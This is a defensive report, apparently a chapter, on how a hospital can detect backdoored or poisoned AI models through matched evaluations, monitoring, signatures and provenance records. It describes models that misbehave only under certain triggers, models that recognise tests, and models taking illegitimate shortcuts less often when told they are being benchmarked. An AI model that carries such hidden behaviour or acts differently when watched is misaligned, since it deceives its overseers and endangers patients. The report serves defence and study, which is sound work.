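Without the clean control, ten correct answers out of ten would have looked like perfect detection. The control shows that a yes from an auditor with these error rates is almost worthless as evidence of a backdoor. If a deployer initially put the chance of a backdoor at 1%, a yes would raise it to only 1.1%.

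A named trigger is much more useful than a general suspicion, partly because a tester can check it. The tester can run new tasks in the setting the auditor named and in a similar one without the suspected feature, then count the faults in each.

The auditor's examples covered both settings because the researchers knew which feature to vary, an advantage a real auditor may lack. With 36 single-agent examples, it would have seen no vulnerable code. The contrast between the settings was also nearly all-or-nothing. Ten runs on one clean model measure how consistent the auditor is on that model, but not how often it would wrongly name a trigger in other clean models.

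### Smaller differences

A real difference between settings may be only a few percentage points. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it pairs of questions unrelated to recipes that differed only by a mention of fish or the sea. The rate of misaligned answers, covering harmful or malicious replies, was 8.7% when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% for a question about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% for one about guests at a seafood dinner party. It was 0% for the ordinary versions of all three questions.

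To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, a tester would need to ask the fishing-trip question 33 times and the dinner-party question about 210 times. A short demonstration could easily miss the bad answers to either question, even in the right setting.

The same researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But with just 20% insecure code, a system prompt that asked for answers in a code-like format raised the rate to 22.3%. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the model passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. Many deployers specify an output format for innocent reasons, such as letting a patient-record system read the answers, so the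 format is one of the features to test.

On some questions, unlike on average, misalignment peaked at a middling share of insecure code and then fell. A deployer should therefore look at results for each task as well as overall. Dubiński and colleagues point out that bad examples can enter training data by accident or through poisoning, and a difference between settings looks the same either way.

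### Running a matched evaluation

Matched evaluation means giving a model the same tasks in settings that differ in a known way. For the hospital's assistant, it could work as follows.

1. The hospital writes a few hundred tasks with known correct answers, such as invented patient records that each list an allergy. It keeps these tasks identical in every setting.

2. It copies its real setting as closely as possible, including the system prompt, the hospital's name, the tools, the documents, the date, the output format and the exact software build.

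3. It makes a neutral setting by replacing whatever identifies it. An invented hospital in another town, with a prompt of similar length and similar tools, is a better comparison than an empty prompt, because ordinary context also changes a model's answers.

4. It runs the suspect model and a clean control in both settings. Whoever scores the answers doesn't know which model or setting produced them.

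5. It compares the error rates. If the suspect model does worse in the real setting by more than the control does, the hospital changes one feature at a time to find out which one matters.

6. It confirms the result on new tasks, and repeats the evaluation after every update to the model, template, libraries or prompt.

CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 followed much of this plan, using the same 50 tasks under each system prompt. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the scores ran from 1 for secure code to 5 for critically vulnerable code. A graded score can reveal a decline in quality that a pass-or-fail result would miss.

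It is safest for the hospital to test both by adding features to the neutral setting and by removing them from the real one, because each method can miss a backdoor that the other finds. Suppose a backdoor needs both the hospital's name and a particular tool, much as the event-stream code needed four conditions at once. Adding either one alone to the neutral setting would have no effect, but removing either one from the real setting would restore normal behaviour. If any one of several features is enough, as in Wang and Mannby's model, removing a single feature from the real setting changes nothing, and the hospital has to start from the neutral setting and add features one by one.

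If the control and the suspect model share a poisoned base model, both may get worse by the same amount in the real setting, and comparing them would miss the problem. The hospital should therefore also check how much each model's performance changes between settings.

### A small example

In a hypothetical test, the hospital runs the component on 200 invented records, once in each setting, and counts the summaries that leave out the allergy.

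| Model | Real setting | Neutral setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 24 of 200 (12%) | 6 of 200 (3%) | 9 points |
| Clean control | 8 of 200 (4%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 1.5 points |

The control's 1.5 points estimate how much the real setting, perhaps because of its longer instructions, affects a model without a backdoor. Subtracting them gives the excess for the suspect model:

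(24 − 6)/200 − (8 − 5)/200 = 9% − 1.5% = 7.5%.

Because the same records appear in both settings, the hospital can also count the records on which the two settings disagree. Suppose the suspect model left out the allergy in only the real setting for 20 records and in only the neutral setting for two. If the setting made no difference, each of these 22 records would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven in the same direction would happen about once in 16,500 tries. If the control's disagreements split five to two, a split at least that uneven in the same direction would happen by chance 23% of the time, so there is little reason to think the setting affects the control. Taking the pairing into account, the 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about 2 to 13 points.

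The hospital goes back to the real setting and replaces one feature at a time. With an invented hospital name, the suspect model leaves out seven allergies. With different tools, a different date or an older software build, it still leaves out 22 to 26. The hospital's name seems to be responsible, even though it has no bearing on a patient's allergies.

Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm. If the hospital tests six features that have no effect, and accepts a 5% chance of error on each, it has a 26% chance of wrongly blaming at least one. Before accusing anyone, it should write new records and repeat the comparison for the name alone. It can keep the model away from patients in the meantime.

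### Who can run the tests

A publisher can't run this evaluation for every customer, because it doesn't know who they are or what their prompts contain. According to earlier research quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), developers do not know how their models are used unless a deployer tells them. The report, from the US standards agency NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with government, industry and academic experts. One participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

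A publisher can still test a model in a wide range of invented settings, as Wang and Mannby did with their multi-agent descriptions. It can also release the tasks with the expected answers, keep older versions of the model available for comparison, and announce every update. These steps don't require a list of customers, and they would save each deployer from designing a test from scratch.

The deployer has the prompts, tools and data needed to test the component, but often lacks the staff. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to hire qualified experts and train existing employees, and asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. Privacy is another obstacle, since logs of real requests may contain personal information. Using invented patient records reduces that problem, and the hospital can run the whole evaluation on its own server.

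Access depends on how the deployer gets its model. The hospital holds the weights, so it can freeze a version and test it for as long as it likes. With an online service, the provider may change the model or the surrounding software between tests. A matched evaluation is only useful for the version tested, and the workshop participants mentioned the strain of keeping up with vendors' rapid releases.

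An outside tester can supply the expertise if the deployer shares its real setting. But participants told NIST that third-party evaluations are often one-off, which doesn't suit a component that changes every month. Hospitals could also share the work. If twenty of them ran the same tasks, each under its own name and instructions, a backdoor aimed at one hospital would make that hospital's results stand out from the other nineteen. A backdoor aimed at everyone who uses a certain records system would affect all twenty, so the group would still need a neutral setting from outside for comparison.

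Rao and colleagues list as open questions who is responsible for monitoring and who should fix the problems it finds. The hospital could sensibly settle these in its contract with the supplier. The contract can require notice of updates and specify who investigates when results differ between the real and neutral settings.

### Staged release and monitoring in use

Even a careful copy of a deployment leaves things out, so the hospital can use a staged release to test a new model on real work while limiting the harm. The hospital can first run the new model on copies of live requests while staff still see the old model's answers. It can then give the new model to a few clinicians, who check every answer, before everyone gets it.

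AI developers have also started to release models to their own staff in stages. According to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, because a short review could not reproduce long tasks on connected systems. The institute argues that testing before release is still necessary but that staged release and live monitoring should become the main controls. A one-day test would also miss a planted backdoor whose trigger arises only in long tasks, although Anthropic was not looking for one.

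Monitoring compares current behaviour with a baseline, and NIST's participants asked for both baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review. If the backdoor activates on nearly every request from the first day, the faulty behaviour becomes the baseline and crosses no threshold. A matched evaluation is better at catching this kind of backdoor, while monitoring is better at catching one that starts activating later. The hospital needs both, and can use the matched results as its first baseline.

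The deployer also has to recognise wrong answers in live use, without correct answers prepared in advance. According to the research that Rao and colleagues reviewed, correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable. Asking users isn't a full solution, because one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Regularly checking a random sample of summaries against the original records would cost more, but it doesn't rely on anyone suspecting a problem.

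Some organisations use one AI model to review the actions and written reasoning of another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor leading models are weakening. Their results concern undesirable agent behaviour in general. A reviewer model would face a further difficulty with the hospital's assistant, because a summary that omits an allergy looks normal unless the reviewer reads the patient's record.

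Someone must also decide beforehand what happens when monitoring finds a fault. Participants in the NIST workshops said this was often unclear. At the least, the hospital should keep the previous version ready to use and save the exact prompt, template and software build that produced each answer, so that it can repeat the request with one feature changed.

### Rare conditions, later conditions and recognised tests

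A backdoor may activate on only a few of the target's requests. Even in the targeted company's software, the event-stream code stole private keys only from wallets with a large balance. If a condition holds for one hospital request in 10,000, a test of 200 typical requests will miss it 98% of the time. The hospital can improve its chances by including requests that involve unusual patients, senior staff and high-risk drugs, but this helps only if some of those requests trigger the backdoor.

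Other conditions that trigger hidden behaviour may not exist yet on the day of the test. The hospital can put next year's date in the prompt and move the server's clock forward, which would expose a trigger like the year in *Sleeper Agents*, but it can't test with a tool it hasn't bought or an update the supplier hasn't released. This is the main reason to repeat the evaluation whenever the deployment changes.

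A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Souly and Kirk (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often do so, though they did not study planted backdoors.

Developers have begun to measure how recognisable their tests are. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except on an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. The developers warn that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and a planted condition could work without producing such a remark.

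Souly and Kirk offer an open tool that measures how easily leading models can identify a given evaluation as a test. The results depend partly on which model wrote the examples of real use. That choice accounted for 11.25% of the variation and could change the ranking of models. This may matter to a hospital that tests a new model by replaying old conversations, because its previous model wrote the earlier replies and the new one might detect this.

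A matched test can also vary the signs that a component is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, with and without a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The line lowered the rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The work covers one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, anyone who had tested only Fable 5.1 would have wrongly expected the line to have little effect on the next version.

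The hospital can run an equivalent test by sending the same invented records through its test server and the live assistant, after warning staff so that no invented patient ends up in the real records. If the live assistant's summaries are worse, the test server's results are falsely reassuring, just as laboratory tests of Volkswagen's cars did not show the high emissions that engineers later measured on the road.

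## What signatures and records of origin can prove, and how widely they are used

After a matched evaluation, the hospital needs to know that its assistant still runs the tested files, and would like to know who made them and from what. Digital signatures and records of origin can provide some of this information without anyone having to guess a trigger.

### How a signature works

A signer has two linked keys. Only the private key, which stays secret, can produce a signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing AI models, published by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. If the publisher of the hospital's model used this format, the process would go as follows.

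1. The publisher's software computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model's folder. This is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one.
2. The software lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result as a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. The hospital downloads everything, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
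5. It checks the manifest's signature with the public key.

If anyone has altered the manifest or any file it lists since the signing, one of the checks fails. This also covers the chat template if it is in one of the listed files.

The hospital must also verify whose public key it holds, because an impostor could supply a false model with a matching key. Sigstore, a widely used signing service, ties each signature to an online account. The signer logs in, signs with a short-lived key and leaves an entry in a public log that only accepts additions. The hospital then checks that the account is the one it expected. IBM, for example, publishes the email address that should appear on signatures for its Granite models.

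Checking a model adds little delay if it happens only occasionally. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds. If that model uses four bytes per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model at one byte each would take about 45 minutes at the same speed. A hospital could wait that long at every update, but perhaps not at every restart. Gan and Ghodsi's software, which does this work on graphics processors, authenticated models up to 269 times as fast.

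### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that somebody with a particular private key signed these exact bytes. It doesn't show that the bytes are harmless, as SolarWinds' signed updates demonstrated, or that the key's rightful owner used it. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signer's own systems are secure, and they mention a case in which a ByteDance intern sabotaged the company's models.

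*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measured the effect of corrupting content before it is signed. In its experiment, one AI agent turned a task's requirements into a signed list for other agents to follow. When the researchers corrupted the text that this agent worked from, one model's rate of unsafe actions rose from 11.1% to 63.9%. In all 23 unsafe cases, the list was already wrong when the system signed it. Similarly, a developer who trained on poisoned data would sign a backdoored model in good faith.

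### Records of how a file was made

A build attestation is a signed statement about how a file was built. The best-known framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the system that ran the build, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the dependencies. PyPI introduced attestations in 2024. They link a package to its public repository and can identify the exact version of the source code (PyPI, 2024).

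Such a record would have made the event-stream attack harder to hide, because the attack's code was missing from the public source. If attestations had been in normal use, the attacker would have had to put the code where reviewers could see it or publish a release without the usual record.

Users can notice a missing or unusual record only if they know what to expect. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists the three ways SLSA offers to form that expectation: from the first release a user installs, from the producer, or from a declaration kept with the source code. The attackers who took over LiteLLM used a stolen publishing token. PyPI points out that attestations let users detect a release made outside a project's usual process. But LiteLLM adopted the publishing method that supports attestations only after the attack, so a release without an attestation would not have stood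 out at the time.

Ultralytics, another AI library, already had attestations when attackers compromised it. The attestations didn't prevent the attack, but Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that they allowed responders to trace the malicious activity. An attestation can also accurately describe a build made from malicious source code.

### Bills of materials for AI

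A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a version for AI with seven groups of entries. For each model, it should give the producer, a hash, the training methods and the lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. For each dataset, it should give a hash, the sources, and how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data. Other entries cover the whole system, including its software and the flow of data between its parts. The list has no specific entry for the chat template or the system prompt, though the hash of a model file covers any template stored inside it.

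Such a list is mainly useful after someone finds a problem. If researchers discover that a dataset has been poisoned, a hospital with a complete list can check within minutes whether any of its models used that dataset.

The entries in a bill of materials are only as reliable as the evidence behind them, and a signature on the list proves who wrote it, not that it is correct. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that labels each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved and links it to the evidence. The paper warns against treating a signed build record or bill of materials as automatic proof that a system is safe.

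### The chain from training data to an answer

The table follows the hospital's assistant through its whole supply chain, on the generous assumption that every party keeps the records now available.

| Step | Record | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A developer collects training data | Dataset entries in a bill of materials | That the list is complete and the data clean |
| The developer trains the base model | Training logs, and experimental proofs of training | That these weights came from that data |
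| The developer publishes the model | Model signature | Anything before the signing |
| Another party fine-tunes it | A named parent model and a new signature | That the parent is the real one, and what the new data contained |
| A repackager compresses it and edits the template | A new signature, and possibly a build attestation | Without the attestation, that the file came from the original |
| Volunteers and companies release libraries | Package signatures and build attestations | That the source code is harmless |
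| The hospital assembles the assistant | Its own bill of materials, with hashes of its prompt and settings | That the parts behave properly together |
| The assistant answers a doctor | The hospital's logs | That a particular version of the model wrote the answer |

The developer's signature stops being useful once a model is fine-tuned, because the weights change and the hashes no longer match. Gan and Ghodsi's software can hash each layer separately, which would confirm any layers that the fine-tuner left unchanged. But in the public models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, further training had changed weights in almost every part of the network.

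The hospital mostly has to rely on the uploader's statement of which earlier model a shared model was built from. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) develops tests of whether one model descends from another, but the researchers treated uploaders' own statements as the most reliable evidence for checking those tests.

The last row has the least support. Sharif notes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no production system signs individual answers in a way that ties them to a model version and its training data. The draft proposes a single scheme for the entire chain, but it has only one author and is not a standard.

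### Proving which data a model learned from

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to fill the gap in the table's second row. In their scheme, the developer gives an auditor the training data, code, settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Repeating the whole training run would take far too much computation, so the auditor uses checks that need less.

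Before training, the developer combines the hashes of all the data into one number, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single record would produce a completely different order, so it is very hard for a dishonest developer to find a false dataset later that fits the same trained weights.

The auditor then tests whether the checkpoints fit that order, using the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Let L(d, W) be the error that weights W make on record d. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation as

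M(d, W) = (average of L(d′, W) over records d′ kept out of training) − L(d, W).

In an honest run, M is highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. Testing 1% of the records takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. If something looks wrong, the auditor can repeat a short stretch of training and compare the weights.

The researchers tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on published models with up to 1 billion. The checks exposed a false history stitched together from two training runs, and detected when a developer had left out data it claimed to have used. Undeclared extra data was harder to find, and the memorisation test missed it because auditors can't test records they have never seen. Repeating the affected stretch of training revealed the extra data even when it made up only 5% of that stretch, or about 0.3% of the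 whole run.

Souly and colleagues needed far less poisoned data than that, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. If the declared dataset contained the poisoned data, the training history would be accurate and the model would correctly pass. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance, and it requires developers to show an auditor their most closely guarded files.

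Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, describe several later projects that create the evidence during training instead. AIBoMGen writes a signed bill of materials as the model trains, with hashes of the data. Atlas, Laminator and AICert rely on processors with built-in security features that can confirm what ran on them. With these, a buyer depends less on the developer's honesty and more on the chip maker's security, but even an accurate record doesn't prevent a model from being poisoned through its training data.

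### How many suppliers keep these records

The best adoption figures are for packages. PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, and 17% of uploads included an attestation (PyPI, 2025). The upload figure doesn't show how many users check the attestations, or whether the packages a hospital needs have them.

An attestation identifies a version of the source code, but it doesn't show who wrote each change. Developers can sign their changes separately, but most don't. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion changes in public code. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 changes and found that 33.27% had correct signatures. Without changes made by bots or through GitHub's website, which signs them automatically, the figure was 9.65%.

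There is no overall count of signed models, and nobody seems to have published the share of Hugging Face models that carry a signature. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle site that signs models automatically as people upload them. This would protect a model from the upload onwards, but not while it is still on the uploader's own machine.

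Erfan and colleagues measured documentation instead. For each of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, they used a standard tool to build a bill of materials from the model's public page and files. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7. Only 39% of the bills of materials named a dataset, and a name is much weaker evidence of which data was used than a hash. Only 211 models had a description the researchers considered meaningful.

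The tool probably caused some of those gaps. Seven entries, including intended use, were empty for all 97,940 models, although many model pages describe intended uses. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may affect the results. The dataset figure is more believable because the tool found dataset information for tens of thousands of models.

Estimates of how often a model's parent is documented depend heavily on where researchers look. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) searched configuration files and the structured header of each model's page, and found text identifying a parent model for 93.46% of the language models in its sample. These raw entries still needed checking. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used only the text below the header, and found the correct parent for 54.3% of 2,055 test cases.

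Organisations describe their own practices more favourably. Help Net Security's *Bridging the AI model governance gap* reports that the software company Anaconda surveyed more than 300 AI practitioners and decision-makers, and 83% said their organisation documents where its foundation models come from. Nearly one in five had no formal documentation.

DigiCert, which sells signing products, surveyed 1,001 IT and security decision-makers online in the United States, Britain and Australia for its *AI Trust Outlook* (2026). Of these, 53% said they could fully trace AI decisions to the models and source data behind them. This is hard to believe of anyone using downloaded models, since most publishers of those models don't even name the training data. Respondents may have been thinking of the documents their systems search.

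### What governments ask for

The EU's AI Act has the firmest requirements. Its Annex IV, as summarised in Friedman and Leiserson's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), requires technical documentation of a system's architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and testing. It does not require a bill of materials as such. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts these duties, which will bind companies once they take effect, with the voluntary G7 list. The documentation duties fall on providers, so a hospital that counts as a deployer, like the one in Bonn, would depend on its suppliers to meet them.

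American guidance is mostly voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as Friedman and Leiserson describe it, emphasises knowing a system's components, dependencies and data sources, and documenting how developers built the model. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in 2023 that software bills of materials should include AI models and their data. In July 2026 it issued *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries. The document updates a 2021 list for software in general.

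The G7 agencies say that their minimum elements for AI "are not mandatory" and that a bill of materials isn't enough alone. They recommend connecting it to tools that track vulnerabilities. Friedman and Leiserson reply that an optional minimum can't serve as a baseline. They count 48 fields, some too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently, and propose a shorter list that customers could write into contracts. A hospital could add these terms without waiting for a law. It could also ask for dataset hashes, which would at least commit the supplier to a claim that somebody could check later.

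### Whether provenance should come first

There is a strong case for starting with provenance, especially against deployment-keyed backdoors. Every test depends on meeting the trigger condition or recognising the bad behaviour, whereas a signature check works the same way however narrow the condition is, and takes hardly more effort when there are more possible triggers. Several of the attacks found on public hubs and registries also relied on impersonation, so a user who insisted on the real publisher's signature would have rejected the fake OpenAI release, the fake Qwen2 models and postmark-mcp.

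Signatures can also reveal when a supplier sends one customer a different file from everyone else. If twenty hospitals compare hashes and they all match, any backdoor aimed at one hospital must be in every hospital's copy, so any of them can look for it.

Relying on provenance means trusting the signer. The people who attacked event-stream and XZ Utils had legitimate rights to publish, so their signatures would have been valid. A hospital that trusts a signed model is also trusting the developer and the developer's employees, data suppliers and computer security. Someone also has to decide which signers deserve trust and act when one of them fails. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that provenance schemes depend on institutional coordination that doesn't yet exist, though its main subject is AI-generated content.

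Signed files still require trust in the developer, but unsigned files also require trust in everyone who could have altered them on the way. The limits of provenance are therefore not a good reason to leave it until later. It makes sense for the hospital to check signatures first, because the checks take little effort and rule out tampering by outsiders, and then to test the files in its own setting, because insiders or poisoned data could still have introduced hidden behaviour. If it records the hashes of the version that passed, its server can refuse to load anything else.
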